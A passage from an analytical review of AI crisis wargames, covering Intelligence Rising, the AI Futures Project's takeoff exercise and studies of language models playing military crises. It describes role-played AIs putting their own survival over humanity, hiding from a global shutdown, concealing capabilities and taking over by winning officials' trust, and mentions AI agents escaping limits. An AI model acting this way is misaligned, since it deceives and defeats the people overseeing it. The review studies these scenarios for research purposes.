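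The mix of players affects all of these results. Existing groups arranged 38 of the 43 games, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities, six student groups and four AI companies. The other five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where interest in AI risk is very high. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or AI governance or were training to do so. This helps with realism, since such players know what a language model is and what regulators have proposed. But many of them also arrived knowing the standard account of an AI race, in which companies cut corners on safety and the United States and China fail to cooperate, and they may have acted it out.

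Unlike RAND's exercises, Intelligence Rising has players who answer the American team's moves, but those playing China were usually Westerners acting on their own idea of the country. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe their players as mostly young, educated and well-off people in Europe and North America. Of the 35 games with a physical location, 21 were in Britain and one was in Asia, in Singapore. Averch and Lavin saw a similar problem with RAND's Red teams.

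The three facilitators also designed the game, wrote the study and regularly compared notes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. They acknowledge these problems and ask other teams to build and run AI role-plays so that people can compare the results. An easier first step would be to have observers who did not design the game record every session on the same form. Researchers could then count how often each pattern occurs and check whether it depends on the facilitator.

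Their claims about the effect on players are even more tentative. They saw large changes in beliefs, and many players became readier to accept that AI could transform society. CSER lists making such AI feel more plausible as one of the game's aims, so this change would be a success as teaching, but it is not evidence that the scenario is right. It is also close to the effect that critics of RAND's crisis games feared. The designers have surveyed players before and after games but had not published the results when the study appeared in February 2025.

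### The designers' timetable

The tree prevents arguments like the one in Two Moonshots over whether a company had reached AGI, because everyone can see on the chart which technology comes next and what it would do. Teams can compete for it, steal it or agree to leave it alone. Facilitators no longer have to make up the state of AI research each turn, so groups with different facilitators at least face the same technologies in the same order.

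The facilitator's judgement still decides some of the most important questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitators differed in how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe, which can determine whether somebody wins or everyone loses. They say facilitators also differed in how they resolved the nationalisation of a company. The study recommends that governments assess nationalisation early in case regulation is not enough. That may be good advice, but the game provides little evidence about whether nationalisation would work, because the result depends on who is running the session.

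The tree also makes the designers' forecast a rule of the game, so players can't discover that language models and reinforcement learning were dead ends, or that a third approach leads to AGI sooner. Some tried to get around the research system by proposing new products and organisations, which suggests that they found it restrictive. The game introduces start-ups only as shock events, much as RAND's Nature team introduced inventions, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that small firms turned out to be leading much of the innovation. They add that companies that give away their models, such as Mistral and Meta, are hard to represent.

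A small change to the dice rules could decide whether a typical game reaches AGI. If a company keeps four units of talent on one lane and needs one success to clear each level, with a 5 or a 6 counting as a success, it clears four levels in about five turns on average. That is ten years at CSER's rate of two years a turn. If only a 6 counted, the company would need nearly eight turns, or more than 15 years, and CSER says that games often span 10 to 14 years.

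In 2020, Avin and colleagues explained that they had deliberately chosen a fast pace to make the game more dramatic and keep the politics within a foreseeable future. They warned players about it in every debrief. By 2025, the facilitators thought their sped-up timetable had been surprisingly accurate. They deserve some credit, because the tree dates from 2020, well before ChatGPT. But accuracy up to 2024 mainly supports the tree's lower levels. It doesn't test the step to AGI, or the assumption that governments and alliances will stay recognisable until then.

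Even the fast timetable can be too slow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect AI to speed up AI research soon, and the tree represents this in a small way, through technologies that bring extra talent. But each added die improves the odds by less than the one before. And if teams allocate their researchers once a turn and must clear one level before starting the next, four levels take at least four turns, or eight years, even for a company that has automated its entire research staff, unless the facilitator sets the rules aside.

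## The AI Futures Project's exercise on rapid takeoff

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing a rogue AI in a crisis simulation. A dozen people sat around a conference table. The players acting as the US president and chief of staff sat opposite Adler, and the man to his left represented everyone working on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months of game time. Adler's character became more capable each round, including at training even stronger AI systems.

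The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, developed the exercise and provided the facilitator. It is best known for AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems become so good at AI research that they speed up their own improvement. By the end of 2027 they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Forecasters call this climb "takeoff". The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what people intended, kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and builds AI that does what people want. Players in the exercise start partway through the scenario and play out their own ending.

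### Roles, rulings and the debrief

The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. The project has run it more than 30 times, for researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists, among others. The scenario begins in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the programming for AI research as well as the best human, works faster, and is cheap enough to run many copies of. China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own version.

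The designers chose this moment because it is the last point in their scenario where their predictions feel anywhere near robust. They think governments are unlikely to intervene much before then. They expect major governments to consider extreme moves afterwards, and they leave those moves to the players.

A session in Montreal started in January 2028 instead, with an AI that works like a remote employee. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the event page from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists roles for the US government, China, the press and public, the AI systems, and a leading AI company. The company's leadership and safety team are separate roles, so the leaders can overrule the safety team, and the safety team can go to the press. Similarly, an employee in AI 2027 resigns and leaks a memo about warning signs to the *New York Times*. By contrast, the company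 in Two Moonshots could only make an announcement.

The Montreal organisers call the facilitator "Reality". Reality plays the rest of the world, decides contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. The role combines those of the referee and Nature in the Social Science Division's 1955 game. The exercise involves more chance than Jones wanted, but less than Intelligence Rising, where dice decide every research project.

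One facilitator has to make all these rulings quickly. A player who commented on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* had spent more than six hours in an AI Futures game and wished the results had depended less on what the game master had time to improvise. The player had learned about as much from another group's 90-minute game.

The exercise resembles RAND's game, but there is little sign that its designers borrowed from it directly. *AI 2040*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, lists precedents for this kind of planning, including pandemic exercises and military games about Taiwan, but not the RAND crisis game. The two groups have been in contact, since the project thanks a Matt Chessen, presumably the co-author of the Two Moonshots report, for reviewing a draft of *AI 2027*.

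In the debrief, players reveal what they hid from each other and sometimes also decide who won. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player describes a session in Washington in which the AI openly went rogue and the players unplugged all the servers around the world. This took a few months, and by then a very smart AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, so they had lost. They hadn't played out the AI's comeback but based the result on their judgement of what a superintelligence could do, and a group with other views might have called the same position a narrow win.

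### An AI with its own player

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person plays the AI, whereas RAND scripted the rogue agents in Robot Insurgency. The player begins by rolling dice for the AI's values. The designers, like Adler, think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful ones might share human values or pursue something else. Adler rolled badly, and his character, though not evil, was to choose its own survival over the good of humanity if the two conflicted.

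If the player keeps the result private, the others have to guess the AI's goals from its behaviour, as people do with a real AI system. In one run, the American AI was on the humans' side, but the other players did not know this. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was holding back, which horrified them. Its player explained only after the game that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

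Giving the AI a definite goal also helps meet Jones's requirement that behaviour in a game be roughly predictable, because the facilitator can ask whether a plan would serve an AI that puts its survival first.

The dice reflect uncertainty better than the written scenario can. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained that the team had forced itself to pick one specific goal for the scenario's AI systems. The systems come to want things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this outcome perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance.

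The designers still have to decide what each number on the die means. If four of the six faces stood for a misaligned AI, about two-thirds of games would have one, whatever the players did. A count of good and bad endings over 30 runs would therefore partly reflect how pessimistic the designers were. Comparing games that had the same roll would be more informative.

One person also has to play what may be millions of copies of an AI. In a later run, the AI's player had copies with different standing instructions come into conflict. During a power struggle at an American lab, it then mattered a great deal who physically controlled the computers and could write those instructions.

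### How much progress fits into one turn

In Adler's session, AI improved at the pace described in AI 2027. This pace makes it hard to choose a turn length, because far more research happens in three months near the end of the scenario than in three months at the start.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures the acceleration with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", here called *m*. If *m* is 5, a company that uses AI in its research makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress and assumes that the company doesn't significantly scale up its computing power. A three-month turn then contains 3*m* months of progress at the human-only rate.

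The values of *m* below come from the forecast. They are assumptions, not measurements, and each row treats *m* as constant during the turn.

| AI at the start of the turn | Assumed *m* | Old-rate progress in a three-month turn | Turn length that would contain three months of old-rate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 15 months | 18 days |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 75 months (over 6 years) | under 4 days |
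| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 750 months (over 62 years) | 9 hours |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 6,000 months (500 years) | about 1 hour |

Each advance is harder than the last, so 62 years of research in one turn would produce less than 62 years' worth of progress at today's rate of breakthroughs. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers alone would typically need 4 years to get from the first row to the second, another 19 to reach the third and another 95 to reach superintelligence. *m* rises as the AI improves. If it grew by the same percentage with each year's worth of progress, from 25 at the second row to 250 at the third, the 19 years of work between them would take about three and a half months. If *m* stayed at 25, a three-month turn would cover about a third of that work.

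AI 2027 describes a slightly faster takeoff, in which AI matches the best human researchers in August 2027 and is vastly better than them by November. Suppose a turn starts in August, and the White House team orders government scientists to test the company's model and report in three months. The players design the tests for a system about as good as the best human researcher. By the time the report arrives, the company has long since replaced the tested model. The company's players may have known this for most of the turn, but the White House players could not change their order until the next one.

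Any delay in getting information has the same effect. A two-week-old report is 2*m* weeks behind at the old pace of progress, which is about a year if *m* is 25 and almost ten years if *m* is 250. If a spy takes a month to get news from a rival's lab, it may be too old to be useful.

Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* describes an adapted version of the exercise, held in Warsaw in September 2025 for 19 leaders of the animal movement. In the game, animal rights advocates organised a strike by vegan employees of a major AI company over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until the game's organisers announced, after the second of four rounds, that American labs had developed AGI. The company could then replace the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them.

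Some of this is realistic, since governments are slow and often work from old information. But a real president could change an order the day the news came in, whereas a player has to wait for the next turn. Averch and Lavin's players at RAND complained about the same thing when the control group moved the calendar forward. In the Washington session, the shutdown failed because it took months, and the game might have ended differently if the facilitator had allowed a faster one.

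### Shorter turns, updates or a fixed schedule

Shorter turns help only at first. Montreal's turns cover one to three months, so a facilitator can slow the clock as events speed up, but when *m* is 250, a single month still contains more than 20 years of progress at the old rate. The three gaps in the forecast add up to 118 years of human-only research. If each turn covered three months of that research, the gaps would take 472 turns, or 236 hours of play at 30 minutes per turn, and a four-hour session has time for only about eight turns.

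Very short turns would also leave most players with nothing to do, since a parliament, for example, can't pass a law in nine hours. Giving the AI and its company several moves for each government move would be more realistic, but the other players would then spend more of the session waiting, as they did in Jones's game.

The facilitator could instead interrupt a turn with news and let teams revise their orders. Jones's control group does something similar when it stops the clock when a team might change its mind. The facilitator could also give the news to only some players. If only the company's leaders hear that the model has improved, the White House will find out only if they tell it, and the debrief can cover what they chose to hide. Interrupting turns is probably the best remedy for outdated orders, but it creates more work for a facilitator who already has to improvise.

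With a fixed schedule of capabilities, like the one in Adler's session, the facilitator does not have to make up the state of AI research. The technology tree in Intelligence Rising serves the same purpose. Players' orders can still become outdated, however. At best, players who know the schedule can write contingent instructions, such as an order to cut off the model's network access once the model can design a successor without human help.

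Players can also take actions that should change the schedule. In one run, missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. In another, the AI systems, all of them misaligned, refused to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control them. A sensible facilitator would treat the schedule as what happens if nobody interferes, interrupt a turn when AI passes a milestone, and slow the schedule when players destroy the computers it depends on.

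### A forecast built into the game

The preset pace is also the main reason to doubt what the exercise can show. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and now supplies the opening and the pace for later ones. A later session that ends much as the scenario does is therefore weak evidence for the scenario.

The project reports that most runs end with the development of superintelligence. This outcome is almost inevitable unless players stop it, because the scenario places superintelligence in December 2027, in the third three-month turn. The reported cyberattacks, invasions of Taiwan and occasional world wars are more informative because players had to choose them.

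The forecast is much less certain than a schedule makes it look. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, but their 80 per cent interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. That month, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

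*When Decades Become Days*, Second Thoughts' critique of AI 2027, illustrates what the highest multipliers require. To speed up research 2,500 times, AI might have to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid the bugs that would otherwise waste half of them, and run them with a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Each would be a remarkable achievement. A player who hears only that the AI has improved again never has to consider whether all four could happen together.

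The designers have answered some of this criticism. Lifland told AXRP that a detailed forecast is less likely to be true than a vague one, but gives critics something specific to disagree with. The team wrote a second ending partly because it worried that a single ending would make the team look more confident than it was. The project offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

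The project's best defence is in *AI 2040*, which argues that most AI policy proposals look worse once somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. An exercise can test a plan in the same way, for example by exploring whether an international shutdown would happen in time if takeoff were this fast. The answer is useful even to someone who thinks such a takeoff has only a one in ten chance, but it isn't evidence for or against that estimate.

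Varying the exercise's assumptions is the obvious way to check its results. Sentient Futures ran the project's exercise once unchanged before adapting it, and reports that all its runs moved towards a conflict between the United States and China. These runs were not independent tests, because the games shared much of their design and the AI Futures Project advised on the adaptation. The project's own game has varied the politics. In one run, an American government far more worried about AI than the designers expect led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the worried government but had too little to offer the United States, and the AI systems won. Each variation was run only once. Running the same opening with *m* at a fifth of its forecast value would show whether the governments failed because they were badly prepared or because no government could have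 kept up.

### Playing something cleverer than the player

Adler admits that a real superintelligence could probably have come up with better plans than any of his. This matters less early in the game, when the AI may be a superhuman coder without being much better than a person at politics, so a well-informed player can imitate it reasonably well. By the third turn, the player has to portray an AI that is better than everyone in the room at everything.

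The AI's player also has the same 30 minutes as everyone else. By the forecast's definition, a superhuman coder does coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best programmer, so in three months each copy could finish what would take that programmer seven and a half years. One commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggested letting an online crowd play the AI, because many people working together could think of more than the human players at the table. This would also give the AI more working time, though the crowd would still be human.

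Much of the AI's superiority has to come from the facilitator's rulings. The player might say that the AI will persuade the president's advisers to trust it, and the facilitator might rule that something so capable would succeed. A human player may therefore plan less well than such an AI would, while the facilitator overstates what it can do. In some games, for example, AI systems have taken over early by winning the trust of important people, but at least one player doubted that real systems would be so persuasive.

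Lifland's reply about the written scenario applies here too. AI 2027 describes a biological weapon because a story needs a specific event, but it treats the method as irrelevant to the outcome once everyone defers to misaligned AI systems. If so, the player doesn't need a brilliant plan and can just say what the AI wants and let the facilitator decide whether it gets it. That is a coherent way to represent a superior mind, but the late turns then mostly reflect the facilitator's beliefs. The early turns are better evidence because people are still choosing whether to trust the AI, and a human can play either the AI or the people making that choice.

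### The planned online version

In 2025, the project advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. It hoped millions of people would eventually play through a takeoff. Language models could play the other characters, so no one would have to facilitate. The team expected the online game to look and feel very different from the in-person game while conveying similar content.

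One person who replied to the post urged the team to design for several human players from the start, with any mixture of people and language models, since this would be hard to add later. Another wanted to help but could not find the rules written down. The person running a facilitated game can fill gaps in the rules by judgement, but software needs either an explicit instruction for every gap or a language model to make the ruling.

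An online version could make the forecast's influence much easier to check, because the project could run the same crisis hundreds of times at different speeds. The results would depend on whether language models play presidents and executives realistically, which researchers have begun to test.

There is no sign that the project has built the online game. In *AI 2040*, the July 2026 post announcing the new scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had spent most of the past year on it. They were unsure what to do next, said it might be another big scenario, and did not mention an online game. Others have gone ahead with smaller projects. A group that met in India in the summer of 2025 built a free single-player exercise run by AI, presented in *Rehearsing the Future*, but its crisis is about election misinformation and does not involve a takeoff.

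## Controlled experiments and language models as players

An online exercise that ran the same crisis hundreds of times would answer the old objection that nobody can replicate a free-form game. Shubik and Brewer recorded that objection in 1971, along with the complaint that such games yield no tangible research results. In games with rigid rules, however, players can seldom explore an option that the designer left out. As a compromise, Shubik and Brewer proposed a game that one person plays on a computer under partly fixed rules.

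In *Gaming*, Brewer (1974) called the problem "resolvable". He thought free-form games were the hardest type to control but the most likely to produce new insights. He also argued that a game's purpose should determine how it is judged, so a teaching game doesn't have to pass the tests of an experiment. On this view, an AGI exercise needs replication to support a claim about what officials in general would choose, but not if it only helps an official notice that a plan is missing.

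To get around Jones's problem of changing players, researchers have since simplified the game so that dozens of human teams can face the same crisis, or replaced the human players with language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.

### One crisis, 48 teams

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified game. It is set in 2026 near the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese militia boats are crowding an American aircraft carrier group and have fired on a helicopter. The American crews are struggling to keep up, and their commander wants permission to use a new AI system that links the ships' defences, picks targets and can fire without a human decision.

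The 214 players came from government, the armed forces, intelligence and universities. They formed 48 teams and played the deputies of cabinet members, advising the president. The president had given them three priorities, in this order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.

In the first move, each team recommended rules for opening fire by selecting any of seven orders, from firing on nearby Chinese vessels to holding fire at all costs. The second move began three days later. Whatever the team had advised, the president had used the weapon, and it had fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The team then chose from 14 responses, including diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations and an attack.

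Every team received the same scripted brief, apart from three details that the researchers varied at random.

| Detail | Versions | Effect on the human teams' choices |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's accuracy in tests | 70–85% or 95–99% | None found |
| The crew's training | Basic or extensive | None found |
| China's reaction to the deaths | Claims control of the sea and air around Taiwan, or calls for calm | Clear effect |

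Surprisingly, the experts' recommendations did not detectably differ between a weapon that misjudges at most 5 per cent of threats and one that misjudges up to 30 per cent, although the second is much more dangerous. If this holds generally, giving officials better technical information about an AI system may affect their decisions less than they expect.

The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect of the weapon's accuracy. Each team gave one joint answer, so 214 people produced only 48 observations. If 24 teams read each version and 12 of those with the less accurate weapon chose some order, about 20 of the other 24 would have to choose it before an ordinary statistical test detected a difference. The game nevertheless established that China's behaviour mattered. A single free-form game could not have established the effect of either factor, because nobody would know what the same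 team would have done with a different brief.

### Why the first round does not change the second

A team that advised against the AI weapon still has to deal with its misfire. First-round decisions also have no effect on the second round of the International Crisis War Game, which tests whether cyberattacks on nuclear command systems make nuclear war more likely. In this game, expert players act as a national security cabinet for three hours and face a scripted opponent.

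This is partly because seven orders that a team can tick or leave blank allow 128 combinations. If each combination led to its own second move, hardly any of the 48 teams would face the same problem. Even with two branches, if only teams that approved the weapon saw it misfire, the researchers couldn't tell whether those teams' later choices came from the misfire or from the boldness that had made them approve it.

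*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-way trade-off between analytical usefulness, realism and engagement. A fixed second round makes the results easier to analyse, but it is less realistic, because a real opponent reacts, and less engaging, because players can't change the course of events. Bored players may also choose without thinking about the consequences, which makes the data less reliable.

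The International Crisis War Game uses invented countries because players tend to caricature real ones. Invented countries only partly solve this problem. In SIGNAL, another game about nuclear escalation, Reddie and colleagues found that players treated a large country at the top of an invented map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe.

Island Intercept, a game about cyber operations, has nearly the opposite design. One side plays the United States and the other China, and an umpire rolls dice to help decide the outcomes of their moves. The players have more reason to care because they can affect each other and win, but their ideas about the two countries may influence the results as much as the cyber weapons do. Its designers run the game repeatedly to prepare a survey experiment, in which they can ask many more people narrower questions.

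RAND's AGI exercises have the drawbacks of a fixed second turn but not all of its benefits. RAND repeats its scenarios, but it didn't randomize the changes between runs of Robot Insurgency, so it can't measure their effects.

### Language models in the players' seats

Few researchers can recruit 48 teams of experts, but a language model can play as often as they like. Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, play the Taiwan game. In each game, one model wrote a conversation among six team members and then chose the team's answers. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

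All three models responded to China's behaviour, as the people had. Lamparth and colleagues also compared how often people and models chose each of the 21 options. They found no significant difference on 16 options for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to the people.

The models were not always more aggressive than the human players. They more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI weapon select targets for a human to fire at. GPT-3.5 was more likely to recommend firing on Chinese vessels when its brief included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

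The study's overall aggressiveness score is harder to interpret because it counts 12 of the 14 responses in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players.

The models' conversations were worse than their choices. The officials they simulated made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling a model that everyone on the team was a strict pacifist, or that everyone was an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to its choices, so a researcher could not have used these models to study how a team's membership affects its advice.

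Newer models have not clearly closed the gap with human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with university students in four crisis simulations. Each group of students represented a government, company or other organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round, but only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would match about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and by the second round the models matched the students little or no more often than that.

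Each role had only one student group, so nobody knows how often two groups of students would have agreed. The students were also not experienced officials. The fall in agreement therefore doesn't mean that the models played badly, but it still matters for AGI exercises, because players have the least experience to guide them in the later turns.

A model may give different answers to the same question from one run to the next. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, each five times, producing about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language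 Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) had already found that rewording a prompt, or just running it again, could change a model's free-form decisions.

Some variation is useful, because groups of people differ too. But Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether the models vary more than officials would. Other results depend on details that a designer might think harmless. The models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, which could reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, changed only the language of a nuclear game and found that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, a difference that is harder to attribute to doctrine.

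Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, makes the more basic objection that professional games study how people reach decisions more than who wins, and that people bring grudges, loyalties and bad memories to those decisions. A model that predicted the average official's choice would still omit these influences. The objection is strong against using models to study human deliberation. It also applies in part to controlled games with human players, which reduce an hour's argument to a few ticked boxes.

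One advantage of models as research subjects is that researchers can record their private reasoning alongside their public messages, as *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) did. The paper still concluded that such experiments can't replace history or research on people.

### Snow Globe

Most of these tests have the model choose moves from a menu, which removes the best feature of a free-form game. Snow Globe, an open-source program from In-Q-Tel, a technology investor for American intelligence agencies, lets players write any move they like. The paper on Snow Globe, *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), traces political-military games of this kind to RAND's Social Science Division and uses the division's term "nature" for events that no player has ordered.

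A language model can fill every role. The program's control agent sends each player a record of events so far and requests a plan. Each player's instructions can include a persona, such as a lawyer or a national leader. On a team, one player acts as leader and combines the members' plans. The control agent then uses the language model to turn all the plans into a story of what happens over a set period, such as a month, and adds the story to the record for the next move. Players can have separate records, with each side's covering only part of what has happened. A person can take over any player's role or act as control.

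Hogan and Brennen made the program produce "nature" by adding three words to the instructions for this story: "Include unexpected consequences."

The Snow Globe paper tested its system on two invented countries with a disputed province. When both leaders were told to avoid war at all costs, one game in 20 ended in armed conflict. With one such "dove" and one "hawk", four in 20 did, and with two hawks, 14 in 20 did. Personas clearly mattered here, unlike in the Taiwan game. One likely reason is that the hawks' instructions explicitly allowed them to start a war, whereas with a label such as "pacifist" the model had to infer what the person would do. Snow Globe also gives each player a separate prompt instead of having one model write the whole discussion.

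The program can run an existing tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, whereas a small group of people would need at least 20 minutes.

Adjudication is less reliable. Hogan and Brennen report that the control agent sometimes repeats itself or invents plans that no player made, which breaks Jones's rule that control must carry out a team's orders faithfully. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that if language models write both the moves and their results, the adjudicator can escalate a crisis even when the players are cautious, and the cause may be hard to find. Matlin argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and would for now use these games only to test AI agents that might influence real decisions.

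The CIA has used Snow Globe mainly to study how people work with AI. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes an April 2025 game with six human players. Each chose a GPT-4o assistant with a persona such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Strategist. The players used the assistants to find facts, compare options and draft recommendations.

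In a survey afterwards, the players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. The ratings show that players liked using the assistants, but they don't measure whether the advice was good, and no group played without assistants for comparison.

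An earlier trial is more relevant to having models play governments. It used Mistral 7B, a small model that often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else. A peaceful ending in a game with that model might result more from this tendency than from the circumstances of the crisis.

### An objective for Red

Several well-known experiments had the opposite result. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

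Payne (2026) tested more recent models in *AI Arms and Influence*, and they went further. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games. None chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

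GPT-5.2 rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause of the difference.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the models' escalation to their training data, because writing about nuclear strategy covers threats and deterrence much more than how leaders back down. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), an article in *War on the Rocks*, offers a different explanation. League and Dawson ran a game about a border crisis between two nuclear powers, in which the AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The players avoided war, and did so again when one of the powers, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When Red was then given an explicit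 objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

They suspect that the game's objectives cause the escalation, but admit that a few runs cannot settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in having no set goals at first and no menu of actions. They propose running games as proper experiments, with enough repetitions to separate the causes.

Other evidence suggests that the game affects how models behave. The hawks in Snow Globe became much more warlike when their instructions changed. GPT-5.2 appears in both Payne's study and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, where every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. A 2 per cent chance per turn would give about a 28 per cent chance of at least one nuclear use over 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games, but GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons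 in 64 per cent of those games. Training data alone can't explain this gap, because the model is the same in both studies.

Training data may still be part of the explanation. An objective could trigger escalation because the model has learned from its training data that states get their way through threats. To separate the effects of objectives and menus, researchers could run four versions of the same crisis: one with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. Testing the role of training would require models trained on different data.

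A human team that has an objective and a limited list of actions may also escalate because of the game. In 1964, Averch and Lavin suspected that this had happened in their RAND games, but they had only three to examine.

### Repeating a crisis that has never happened

Repeating a game makes the result more precise. If half of 20 games end in war, the standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result, is about 11 percentage points. With 2,000 games it is about one point. But if the scenario assumes that AI improves far faster than it really would, all 2,000 games share that mistake, and running more of them would not correct it.

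Researchers can check language models as players by giving them and officials the same brief and comparing their answers. They can also check an ordinary crisis scenario, to some extent, against past events. Jensen and colleagues drew on databases of past international crises when they wrote theirs. Designers of AGI exercises have no such record, because no government has yet faced the crises in Two Moonshots or Robot Insurgency. Smaller incidents are beginning to help, such as the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which Cohen cites. That incident offers some evidence of how AI agents behave when they escape their limits, but not of how a president would respond to agents taking over factories.

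Language models may also be better suited to playing the AI than the president, because Cohen's complaint that they don't behave like people matters less when the role is an AI. But today's models are not the future system in the scenario, and a model might copy the rogue AIs in its training data, including those in published takeover stories. Hundreds of games could then end in the same betrayal without providing independent evidence that it is likely.

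Repeating a game is most useful when researchers vary an assumption that people disagree about. In Two Moonshots, for example, RAND could tell half the groups, chosen at random, that government scientists had confirmed the company's claim to have built AGI. Participants asked for better technical verification, and the comparison would test whether having it changes their advice. With ten groups, the experiment could detect only a very large effect. Researchers could have language models play the game first to help find unclear wording and choose which differences to test on people.

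A fair comparison needs a stable brief and answers that researchers can count, but a menu written before play leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. This is a serious problem when the subject is a new technology. Designers could reduce it by starting with open play and turning the players' ideas into options for a controlled game. They could also include a "none of the above" answer. When Jensen and colleagues added that option to a sample of their arms-control questions, models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time proposed cooperation with conditions, which the original menu had not offered.
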